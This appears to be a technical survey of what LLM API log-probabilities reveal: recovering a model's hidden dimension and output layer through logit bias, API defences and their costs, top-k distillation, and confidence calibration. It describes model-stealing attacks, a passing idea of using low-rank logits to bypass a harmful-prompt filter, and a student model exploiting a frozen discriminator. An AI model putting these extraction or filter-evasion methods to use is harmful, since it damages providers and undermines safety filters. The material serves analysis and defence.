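|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The singular values can also reveal how a model normalises (rescales) its internal vector just before the output layer. One common method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and later adds a constant vector, which restores it. The alternative, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. If the user subtracts the average logit vector over all prompts from each logit vector, the constant cancels out and the dimension count drops by one, but only for LayerNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in ada and babbage.

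Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of GPT-3.5's hidden dimension. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 distributions from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They concluded that the hidden dimension was probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty measurements make the count too high. About 500 corrupted vectors would account for the difference.

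The point about faulty measurements is reasonable, but the appeal to powers of two is weak. Some models have hidden dimensions that are not powers of two, including babbage-002 (1,536) and two of the LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). The data support an upper limit of about 4,650 better than an exact value of 4,096. Carlini and colleagues' results cannot settle the matter because they withheld the figures and measured different versions of the model.

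### What the hidden dimension says about a model's size

The hidden dimension is a model's width, and wider models usually have more parameters. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096, such as Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B, have around 7 billion parameters. They infer that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number of parameters for each token, since unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse.

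The hidden dimension is only a rough guide to parameter count, because the number of layers matters too. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and a hidden dimension of 1,600. Pythia-1.4B is wider, at 2,048, but has slightly fewer parameters because it has 24 layers to GPT-2 XL's 48. The hidden dimension is an even weaker guide for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Such a model's total parameter count can be several times the number it uses per token, and the hidden dimension doesn't indicate the ratio.

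The output layer is the only part of the model whose size follows directly from *h*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, it has about 410 million parameters.

### Recovering the output layer itself

The calculation that produces the singular values also produces the directions in which the logit vectors extend. The first *h* of these span the same subspace as the columns of the output layer **W**, so the user can obtain a matrix equal to **W** multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix **G**. Recovering this matrix requires logits for the whole vocabulary, so it costs more than measuring *h*.

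More queries would not reveal **G**. In the toy model, doubling the first column of the output layer while halving the first number in every internal vector leaves all the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that standard transformers always allow some such changes, because the earlier layers can compensate. For a model with 2,048 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, **G** has 4.2 million entries, about 2 per cent as many as the output layer.

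To check their results, Carlini and colleagues used the real weights to find the best possible **G** and measured the remaining error. The root-mean-square error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. On the open models it was at most 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised layer. An outsider could not perform this alignment without the real weights. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the output layers of the other three OpenAI models, to keep the weights secure.

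A user can narrow down **G** because the model normalises its internal vectors to a fixed length. The vectors therefore lie on a sphere, which the output layer turns into an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid determines **G** up to a rotation, which leaves about half as many unknown numbers. Khilar did this to machine precision on his 64-dimensional toy model. This is impractical on large models because the computing time can grow with the sixth power of *h*, so doubling *h* may multiply the time by 64. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only on Pythia-14M, a very small model.

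They also suggest using the fact that providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits. Only the correct **G** should produce a matrix whose entries all match values that the storage format allows. However, the search for this **G** belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general solution.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer, though it might help with other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues describe one modest use, finding tokens that a model can never rank first. In the toy model, the logit of "clear" is always halfway between those of "grey" and "red", so "clear" can tie for first place but never hold it alone. A user who knows the subspace of a commercial model's logits could look for similar tokens in that model.

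### Why the method stops at one layer

The method works because the step from the internal vector to the logits is linear. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, which contain nonlinear steps.

Khilar argues that a better technique would not remove the obstacle, because very different weights in the earlier layers can produce identical outputs. In his two-layer toy model, one weight matrix has 2,048 entries and acts on vectors of 64 numbers, but its inputs vary in only eight directions. Weights that act on the other 56 directions never affect the output, so changes to 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters are undetectable. He also widened the layer by adding two units whose effects cancelled out, and every output stayed the same.

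The figure of 87.5 per cent for undetectable parameters depends on the toy model's very limited inputs. In a real model, the inputs to a layer may vary in most of the available directions, so fewer weights would have no effect. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models as an open problem. His argument also concerns only recovering the original weights, and a copy with different weights but the same outputs would be just as useful to a competitor.

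### Defences and their costs

Removing logit bias is the most reliable API change a provider can make to protect the hidden dimension and output layer. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering full distributions without logit bias. The provider would also have to withhold prompt log-probabilities, which give the probability of any token that a user submits. Developers could no longer use logit bias to ban tokens, force a choice between labels or steer a model's output. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might leak the same information.

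A block-list would let developers ban tokens but not raise their probabilities. Carlini and colleagues write that this would prevent their attack, but this is true only if the API computes log-probabilities before applying the ban. Otherwise, a user could ban one token outside the top k at a time and calculate its probability from the change in the top token's log-probability, as they could with a bias of −1.

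A provider could instead refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. OpenAI's decision to stop the bias from affecting the returned list has a similar effect. Developers keep both features but can no longer force a fixed set of answers onto the list and compare their probabilities. This defence makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a user can still search for logits with the bias alone. Carlini and colleagues estimate a roughly tenfold increase, which would have raised the cost of measuring babbage from $2 to about $20. Finlayson and colleagues add that users need to collect the initial *h* vectors only once and could share them. At the best search rate of 3.7 calls per logit, recovering each later distribution from a model with 4,096 dimensions would then take about 15,000 calls instead of 370,000.

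Adding noise to the logits protects the output layer better than it protects the hidden dimension. Khilar added random noise to the logits of a toy model, which had a typical size of 1. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the method still found the right dimension when the noise was as large as the logits. At that noise level, the ratio between the 64th and 65th singular values was 2.6, down from about 25,000 at the lowest level, so the result might not hold for a larger model with less regular data. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would also harm users, because it would put "grey" ahead of "clear" in the four-token example about a quarter of the time.

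*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits to disrupt measurement of the hidden dimension, and reports that this can work while keeping the model useful. Khilar's results suggest that independent random noise would not be enough.

Storing the weights at lower precision doesn't prevent recovery of the hidden dimension either. Carlini and colleagues found the same dimension for LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits, as expected, because a rounded output layer still has only *h* columns.

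Rate limits would rely on the user needing more than *h* logits for each prompt. If an API allowed 800 biased calls per prompt and each revealed five logits, the user would get 4,000, too few to identify a hidden dimension of 4,096. Ordinary developers would rarely reach such a limit, but the provider must set it without reference to the real *h*, or users could estimate *h* from the limit. The provider must also combine all its customers' records to catch someone who uses several accounts, which creates a privacy risk. Monitoring for suspicious query patterns would avoid a fixed limit, but Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often evade such systems.

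A provider can also make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues added columns to the output layer of GPT-2 Small and random numbers to its internal vector, so that its hidden dimension appeared to be 1,024. The added columns have to be large enough to look real but small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. The random numbers would presumably also have to stay the same across calls with the same prompt, since a user assembles a logit vector from many calls. This defense requires some extra computation and makes the output slightly noisier, and users can still measure the logits.

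Changing the architecture would remove the weakness altogether, but it would cost much more because the provider would have to train a new model. One option is to insert a nonlinear layer wider than the vocabulary just before the logits. With 100,000 tokens, the final matrix alone would have more than 10 billion entries, more than all the parameters in LLaMA 7B. Finlayson and colleagues suggest alternatives such as models that work with individual bytes. These have only about 256 possible outputs, far fewer than *h*, so their logit vectors can fill the whole space and reveal nothing about the hidden dimension.

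### Low rank across whole sequences

The output layer limits the rank of the logits for the next token only. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for similar low-rank structure over longer stretches of text. They built matrices with a row for each of up to 10,000 text openings and a column for each pairing of a continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the token's logit after the opening and the continuation. The rank of such a matrix, the number of dimensions its rows occupy, can be far higher than *h* because each continuation changes the internal vector nonlinearly.

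The matrices were nevertheless close to low-rank for all the trained models tested, including OLMo-7b, Gemma-1b and the non-transformer Mamba-1.4b. Their singular values decline gradually, with the *i*-th roughly proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>, and show no sudden drop of the kind that reveals *h*. The exponent α was slightly above 1/2 for most matrices and 0.536 for OLMo-7b.

A fixed number of dimensions can approximate the matrix to a given accuracy, however large the matrix becomes, if the exponent is above 1/2, but the number needed for high accuracy grows with the matrix if the exponent is lower. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so the pattern emerges during training.

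Golowich and colleagues used this structure to continue a prompt without submitting it during generation. They approximated the prompt's logits by a weighted sum of the logits for unrelated prompts and drew each new token from the resulting distribution. Across 50 target prompts, this came closer to the real model's predictions than an earlier training checkpoint did, even when the unrelated prompts were scrambled tokens. Such a method might bypass a filter that blocks harmful prompts. However, they had to submit the target prompt with many continuations to find the weights. They expect that a different model could supply the weights but did not test this.

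In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) give an algorithm that learns a whole model from its logits, and prove that it works under certain conditions. The algorithm stores logits for a set of openings and a set of test continuations. It approximates the logits for any new text as a weighted sum of the stored ones, then checks the result against the real model on fresh continuations. If the two disagree, it adds a continuation where they differed to the test set and starts again. Each added continuation provides a direction that the set lacked, so if the model's logit matrices have rank *d*, this can happen only about *d* times for each position in the text.

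The algorithm copies the model's behaviour, so it doesn't have to identify the original weights. It needs logits because text alone is not enough in general. Even a rank-2 model can encode a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples.

This result is far from applicable to commercial models. The proof requires the approximation error to shrink in proportion to 1/*d*<sup>*C*</sup> for some large constant *C*. On the open-weight model OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues measured a decline of only about 1/*d*<sup>0.1</sup>, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many dimensions. Each query must also return the logits of the entire vocabulary, and rebuilding those through a commercial API now takes hundreds of thousands of calls. The proof bounds the number of queries by a polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length, but that bound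 could still be enormous.

Their demonstration used a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. At rank 4,000, the copy produced readable but flawed text, including a story about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

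## Training a smaller model on top-k probabilities

Distillation is a much more common way to copy a model's behaviour. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, using either the teacher's text or the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. A top-k list can help the student learn faster, but if training treats unlisted tokens as having zero probability, the student wrongly learns that they cannot occur.

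### What a soft label teaches

*Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) traces the standard method back to work by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015. The student's target at each position is a soft label, which gives probabilities over several tokens instead of one correct token. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution *p* and the student's distribution *q*:

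$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Until then, each training step pushes the student's logit for token *i* up or down in proportion to *p<sub>i</sub>* − *q<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose the prompt is "Tomorrow will be" and the teacher gives a probability of 0.6 to "sunny", 0.2 to "cloudy", 0.1 to "wet" and 0.1 to all other tokens together. If the student gives "cloudy" only 0.05, the soft label pushes it up by 0.15. If the developer has only a text in which the next word is "sunny", the target for "cloudy" is zero and the push is −0.05, which moves the student further from the teacher's 0.2.

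This error averages out over many samples of text. If the teacher completes the sentence repeatedly, "cloudy" comes next a fifth of the time, and the average push is 0.2 × 0.95 − 0.8 × 0.05, which is again 0.15. Training on text sampled from the teacher at a temperature of 1 therefore moves the student towards the same distribution as full soft labels, but with more noise. The noise matters because most long passages occur only once in a training set, so the student sees only one of the possible next tokens after each.

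Hinton and colleagues also flattened both models' distributions with the same temperature *T*, which gives unlikely tokens more weight in training. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Sparse Knowledge Distillation*, note that a developer without the logits can flatten a distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. This requires the whole distribution, because the result depends on how the tail is divided among tokens, which a top-3 list doesn't show. At *T* = 2, the tail in the example grows from 0.1 to 0.17 if it belongs to one token, but to 0.67 if 100 tokens share it equally.

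In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained students with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text to measure what soft labels add. A student trained on the text alone had a loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, of 2.81. The loss was 2.75 for a student that also had full distributions from a teacher with 3 billion parameters, which means it typically gave the actual token about 6 per cent more probability.

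Anshumann and colleagues calculate that storing full distributions for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. To save space, developers truncate these distributions even when they own the teacher. Much of the evidence on top-k distillation comes from this setting, where the developer can choose any *k*.

### Handling the missing tail

The simplest approach is to rescale the listed probabilities so that they sum to 1. With a top-3 list in the example, the targets are 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111, and zero for every other token. A student trained on these targets becomes overconfident about the listed tokens and learns to give the others almost no probability.

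The student still moves towards the rescaled distribution if the listed probabilities are left at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If *M* is their sum, 0.9, the push on a listed token becomes *p<sub>i</sub>* − *Mq<sub>i</sub>*, which reaches zero only when *q<sub>i</sub>* equals *p<sub>i</sub>*/*M*, or 0.667 for "sunny". Training always pushes unlisted tokens down. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) uses this version and says that it accounts for the partial mass exactly, but the only effect of not rescaling is that positions with a large tail count for slightly less in training.

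A better option is to treat all unlisted tokens as a single "everything else" category with a target of 0.1. The developer adds up the student's probabilities for these tokens and compares the total with the target. If the total is 0.2, training lowers each token's probability in proportion to its current value. The listed tokens keep their correct targets of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, but the student isn't trained on how the teacher's remaining 0.1 is divided among the unlisted tokens. According to Yuan and colleagues, the developers of the LFM2 models use a similar loss, with one term for the list's total probability and another for the proportions within it.

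The developer could also spread the 0.1 evenly over the unlisted tokens. Flouro and Chadwick suggest choosing the completion with the highest entropy, which usually gives the same result. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each unlisted token would then have a target probability of about one in a million, so "windy" would be no more likely than a fragment of computer code.

Another method gives the missing 0.1 to whichever token comes next in the training text. If that token is "windy", its target is 0.1, and if it is "sunny", its target rises to 0.7. This method still favours the listed tokens. If the text follows the teacher's distribution, the targets for the listed tokens average 0.66, 0.22 and 0.11, leaving only 0.01 for the tail.

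Anshumann and colleagues instead propose sampling tokens at random from the teacher's full distribution and using their frequencies as the target. Ten draws might give "sunny" six times, "cloudy" twice, and "wet" and "windy" once each. Each target is noisy, but the average over many targets is close to the teacher's distribution, including the tail.

The table below gives their results for the 300-million-parameter student. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities the student assigns to its predictions and how often those predictions are correct.

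| Treatment of the tail | Tokens kept per position | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | None | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| List rescaled to sum to 1 | 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Tail spread evenly | 50 | 2.85 | 0.4% |
| Single "everything else" category | 50 | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| Tail given to the actual next token | 50 | 2.76 | 1.3% |
| Random sampling | 12 on average | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | All | 2.75 | 0.7% |

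Spreading the tail probability evenly fixed the calibration but made the student worse than one trained without a teacher. Random sampling with 12 tokens matched the full distribution. The angle between its updates to the student's parameters and those from the full distribution was 4 degrees, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens and 30 degrees for the top 300.

A user cannot apply random sampling to a top-k list because the list omits the less likely tokens, but a user with text-only access could sample by requesting the next token repeatedly at a temperature of 1, since each response is one draw. Collecting 12 different tokens would take at least 12 calls per position, and many more where the teacher gives one token nearly all the probability. Fewer draws may be enough, since an average of 2.4 different tokens per position lowered the loss to 2.77.

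### How long the list needs to be

When Anshumann and colleagues ignored the tail, students trained on short lists did worse than a student trained without a teacher. Their loss was 3.04 with 3 tokens, 2.87 with 12 and 2.82 with 25, compared with 2.81 without a teacher. The loss fell to 2.77 with 100 tokens and 2.76 with 300. Nie and colleagues found a similar trend on their Qwen model, where the student's divergence from the teacher fell from 3.15 at *k* = 1 to 0.69 at *k* = 100.

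With 20 tokens, the most that OpenAI's API returns, the loss depended heavily on how the tail was handled. It was 2.83 without any correction and 2.76 when the missing probability was assigned to the actual next token. Training with this correction gave about three-quarters of the improvement that full distributions gave. A user can make the correction with only an ordinary top-20 list and the training text.

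However, loss on ordinary text doesn't fully measure how good a student is. In a larger test, Anshumann and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The student trained on uncorrected top-12 lists had a worse loss than one trained without a teacher (2.50 against 2.37), but a better average score on standard benchmarks (56.6 against 55.6). On open-ended instructions graded by a larger model, the top-12 student again did worse (58.0 against 60.2).

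Yuan and colleagues at Baidu tested list lengths on a much larger scale. Their teacher was DeepSeek V3.1 Base, and their student used 4.5 billion of its 24 billion parameters for each token. They trained a copy of the student on 100 billion tokens for each value of *k*, always rescaling the list. The table shows how often the list contained the actual next token and how each copy scored on three benchmarks. HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, MATH-500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests programming.

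| Training target | Actual next token on the list | HellaSwag | MATH-500, solved within 16 attempts | HumanEval, solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 79.0 | 30.0 | 19.5 |
| Text alone | – | 79.1 | 60.8 | 29.6 |
| Top 1 | 71.6% | 74.3 | 34.5 | 37.2 |
| Top 4 | 86.4% | 78.8 | 54.6 | 27.9 |
| Top 16 | 93.5% | 78.8 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| Top 64 | 97.0% | 79.0 | 30.8 | 22.4 |
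| Top 256 | 98.8% | 79.2 | 30.9 | 22.8 |

Yuan and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off. When the actual next token is missing from the list, soft-label training lowers its probability, whereas training on the text would raise it. The token is missing at 28 per cent of positions with a top-1 list and at 1 per cent with a top-256 list. But a longer list also spreads probability over more alternatives, so the average target for the actual token falls from 0.716 at *k* = 1 to 0.636 at *k* = 256. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this weakens training on long chains of mathematical reasoning, where each step must be precise.

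This explanation doesn't fully account for the sharp fall on MATH-500 between the top 16 and the top 64, since the targets change little over that range. The student may also have had little left to learn from long lists, because Yuan and colleagues had made it by repeatedly shrinking a DeepSeek model and distilling after each step. The top-256 student scored less than one point above the starting model on MATH-500. The text-only student learned from a corpus that Baidu had collected, so its strong result doesn't show how text written by the teacher would compare with top-k lists.

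Ryskulov and colleagues at Multiverse Computing report that storing 100 probabilities per position gave almost the same training loss as running the full teacher during training. Each training step took 18.5 seconds instead of 25.9, and peak memory fell from 103 to 78 gigabytes. These savings only matter to developers who have the teacher's weights, since API users don't run the teacher themselves.

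### Obstacles to distilling through an API

The losses described so far assume that the teacher and student share a vocabulary. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that incompatible tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, make training on probabilities difficult. Suppose the teacher has a single token for "cloudy" and the student writes it as "cloud" followed by "y". The student's target for "cloud" should then include the probability of every teacher token that begins with those letters, and some of these may be missing from the top-k list. The two models' token positions also no longer match. Training on the teacher's text avoids these problems, because the student's tokenizer can split the text again.

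The teacher may also be unfamiliar with the student's training data. Anshumann and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher lowered a student's loss on a new collection of web text only from 2.99 to 2.98. After they trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of that text, the student's loss fell to 2.96. An API user could do this only if the provider offered fine-tuning, and even then probably not with that much text.

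Another obstacle is that most APIs return top-k lists only for text that the teacher generates. To get lists for every position in another text, the user has to submit each prefix of the text separately and request one more token each time. A text of 1,000 tokens would take about 1,000 calls and 500,000 input tokens. A chat interface might not continue the text directly, which would make the probabilities less relevant. With prompt log-probabilities, the user could score the same text in one call.

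This limitation matters most for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it. A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Once it makes an error that the teacher wouldn't make, it has to continue from a kind of text it has not seen in training, which can lead to further errors. On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own answers.

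The usual target is the divergence in the opposite direction, *D*(*q*‖*p*). Averaging log *q* − log *p* over the tokens the student wrote gives a simple estimate of it. If the student writes "wet" with probability 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.1, that token contributes log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the student less likely to write it there.

Only some on-policy methods require full access to the teacher's logits, although *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement for on-policy methods in general. The simple estimate needs only the teacher's log-probability for each token that the student wrote, which prompt log-probabilities provide even without a list of alternatives. An ordinary top-20 list is a poor substitute because it takes one call per token and gives no value for tokens outside the top 20, where the student's worst mistakes are most likely to fall.

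### How much skill a student recovers

Nie and colleagues tested whether a student that matches the teacher's probabilities also gains its abilities. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on 7,473 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on 500 test problems from 4.0 to 44.6 per cent. This trained model was the teacher, and each student started from the original Qwen3-0.6B. They then measured how much of the 40.6-point improvement each student recovered, so a student with an accuracy of 24.3 per cent would have recovered half.

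Nie and colleagues used three random seeds for each method. The table shows the averages, along with how much closer each student came to the teacher's distribution on Wikipedia text than a student trained without a teacher.

| Information from the teacher | Training text | Gap in distributions closed | Test accuracy | Added skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wikipedia | 0% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
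| Top-k list | Wikipedia | −14% | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Top-k list, with a loss that also matches rankings | Wikipedia | 60.0% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia | 96.9% | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-k list | Mathematics questions | 98.4% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits | Mathematics questions | 99.0% | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Generated solutions | Mathematics questions and solutions | – | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Generated solutions and logits | Mathematics and Wikipedia | – | 45.7% | 102.6% |

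Generated solutions were by far the most useful single source, although the student saw only 2,000 of them. Training on top-k lists for mathematics questions gave 11.8 per cent, hardly better than the 8.4 per cent from training on Wikipedia with no teacher. The top-k results ranged from 7.9 to 14.3 per cent across three seeds.

The students trained on logits or top-k lists for mathematics questions received probabilities only for the text of the questions. They could learn how the teacher predicted a question would continue, but not how it worked through a solution. Nie and colleagues conclude that a student needs the teacher's solution steps to learn mathematical reasoning.

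Full logits did much better than top-k lists on the same questions. This may be because the student and teacher began as the same model. The teacher computes its 151,936 logits from an internal vector of only 1,024 numbers, so a student with nearly the same output layer can match all the logits only by producing nearly the same internal vector. Learning to produce that vector could transfer to the student some of the changes that fine-tuning made to the teacher's earlier layers. A list of 20 values would restrict the internal vector far less. If this explanation is right, full logits would help less when the student starts from a different model.

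A student's closeness to the teacher also did not always match its skill, because the two depend on different parts of the distribution. In the test, students always chose their most likely token, so only the top-ranked token affected the answer. In the "Tomorrow will be" example, a student that gives "sunny" 0.95 and the remaining categories 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 has a divergence of 0.58 from the teacher but chooses the same word. A student with probabilities of 0.38, 0.42, 0.1 and 0.1 has a divergence of only 0.13 but chooses "cloudy". This may explain why plain top-k lists did surprisingly well on Wikipedia. In a separate comparison at *k* = 20, the plain-list method matched the teacher's first choice 81.0 per cent of the time, against 75.9 per cent for the method that also matched rankings.

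The measurements of closeness also come from Wikipedia text, so they are weak evidence about mathematics. A student could close 99 per cent of the gap on Wikipedia text and still differ from the teacher in the middle of a calculation.

The results were different for programming. Nie and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-0.6B on 374 Python problems, which raised its pass rate from 2 to 29 per cent. Students trained on top-20 lists recovered 46.3 per cent of this improvement, compared with 44.4 per cent for those trained on full logits and 100 per cent for those trained on generated programs. The difference between top-20 lists and full logits is about one problem on a test of 200, so the full distribution added nothing measurable. Nie and colleagues attribute the contrast with mathematics to differences in how the model stores the two skills, but did not test this explanation.

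These results all come from one very small model, with students that had the same size and starting weights as the teacher. When Nie and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, top-k lists no longer brought the student closer to the teacher than training without a teacher did, and full logits closed only 8.4 per cent of the gap. Nie and colleagues did not measure skill in that test, so it remains unclear how much skill a small student could recover from a much larger teacher.

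The experiment also didn't separately test top-k lists along the teacher's solutions, which is how OpenAI's API would return them. Getting probabilities for the user's own questions would require prompt log-probabilities. The last two rows of the table give the most relevant comparison: adding logits to generated solutions raised accuracy from 43.0 to 45.7 per cent. This gain is more than twice the variation between seeds (about one point for each method), but small compared with the 39 points that the solutions alone added.

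### Learning from text alone

The standard text-only method is sequence-level distillation, in which a developer collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to reproduce them. Nie and colleagues used this method for their generated solutions. The method gives the student no feedback on its own writing, but researchers have recently found ways to provide such feedback without the teacher's probabilities.

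Chi and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, train a second model, a discriminator, to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's. The student then learns through reinforcement learning to write answers that score higher. The discriminator keeps learning while the student trains. When they froze it, the student began exploiting the discriminator's weaknesses after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

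SODA, a method by Chen and colleagues, replaces the discriminator with fixed pairs of answers. Before training, the student answers every prompt once. After a short period of sequence-level distillation, the developer trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own earlier one. The rejected answers show the student its own habitual mistakes. When Chen and colleagues used another model's answers instead, the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 49.2 to 48.0.

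Both papers used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and GPT-4o as the judge. A score of 50 means GPT-4o rated the student's answers as highly as its own. The table gives the scores on a test set of user conversations, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

| Student | Before distillation | Sequence-level distillation | Discriminator | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
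| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Across four students and four test sets, SODA matched or beat the discriminator method in 15 of 16 cases, with an average lead of 0.9 points. Training Qwen2.5-7B on eight processors took about 4 hours, compared with 40 hours for the discriminator method, and used 27 per cent less memory. Chen and colleagues copied the discriminator method's scores from the earlier paper instead of running it again, so small differences may come from differences in set-up.

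Even before distillation, the students scored at most 7.7 points below GPT-5-Chat, so the scale barely separates strong models from weak ones on ordinary conversations. These scores therefore don't mean that an 8-billion-parameter model has become as capable as GPT-5-Chat. A test of difficult mathematics or programming would probably show a much larger gap. The results show that a student can benefit from feedback on its own writing when the developer has only the teacher's text. Neither paper compared its method with training on top-k lists.

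### What a top-k list adds to the text

A user who trains on a commercial model's answers already has the text, and a top-k list adds the exact probabilities of the most likely tokens. Without the list, the user could only estimate these from many samples. But the list leaves out the less likely tokens, which introduces an error that sampled text doesn't have. The user can largely correct this error by grouping those tokens into an "everything else" category or by giving the missing probability to the actual next token.

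The top-k list should help most when answers are short and their text carries little information. For example, a user might want to train a small model to sort headlines into categories. If the teacher gives "Politics" a probability of 0.6, "Business" 0.3 and "Technology" 0.1, one call returns all three values. Estimating them from text alone would take hundreds of calls. The list probably contains nearly all the plausible answers, so leaving out the tail loses little. The user can also add up the probabilities of each category's different spellings, which avoids the problem of the two models having different tokenizers.

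When answers are long, a student model can learn most of what the teacher can offer from the text alone. In Nie and colleagues' tests, generated solutions alone recovered 96.1 per cent of the added skill in mathematics and all of it in programming. Withholding top-k lists would therefore do little to stop people copying reasoning skills, which matters for laboratories that have accused others of unauthorised distillation. The lists could still reduce the number of answers a user has to buy, but none of these experiments measured this.

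## Token probabilities as a measure of correctness, and their substitutes

A top-k list can also help a user decide how far to trust an answer. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the list shows the probability of "B". The user can treat that probability as the chance that the answer is right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the answers given a probability of 0.9 are right. Some models are close to calibrated and others are not, and the training that turns a model into a chat assistant often makes calibration worse.

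### Why a likely token may not be a likely truth

A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token next. This can differ from the probability that the answer is true, even in a well-trained model.

One reason a token's probability is an imperfect measure of correctness is that different wordings of the same answer, such as "8" and " eight", split the probability between them. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) reduces this problem by fixing the answer's format in the prompt and matching the spaces that normally precede a token.

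Some questions also have several right answers. If a model is asked to name a prime number below 20 and spreads its probability evenly over all eight, each answer has a probability of only 0.125, even though all of them are correct.

A model can also learn errors from its training text. For this reason, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) predicts poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on the same questions when the prompt listed the possible answers. Calibration can therefore depend as much on how a question is asked as on its subject.

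### Turning log-probabilities into a confidence score

For multiple-choice questions, the usual method is to label the options with letters, read the probability of each letter and divide it by the sum of the letter probabilities. Suppose the top-5 list for the first token of the answer is "B" 0.60, "C" 0.20, "The" 0.08, "A" 0.04 and "Answer" 0.03. The probabilities of the three listed letters sum to 0.84, so "B" gets a confidence of 0.60/0.84, or 0.71.

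Option D is missing from this list, but its probability can't exceed that of the last listed token, 0.03. The confidence in "B" is therefore at least 0.60/0.87, or 0.69, so the omission hardly matters. Missing options matter much more if the model starts its answer with a phrase. If "Based" has a probability of 0.9 and "B" is the only letter on the list, at 0.02, dividing by the sum of the listed letters' probabilities gives "B" a confidence of 1. Users should check that the labels account for most of the probability before rescaling.

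The result also applies only to comparisons among the given options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse because the models chose that option too rarely.

For free-form answers, Kadavath and colleagues used a second prompt, in which they gave the model the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The confidence score, P(True), is the probability of "A". This requires one more call but needs the log-probabilities of only one token, however long the answer is. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. It improved when they added 20 examples and, on tasks with short answers, when they showed the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking about one of them.

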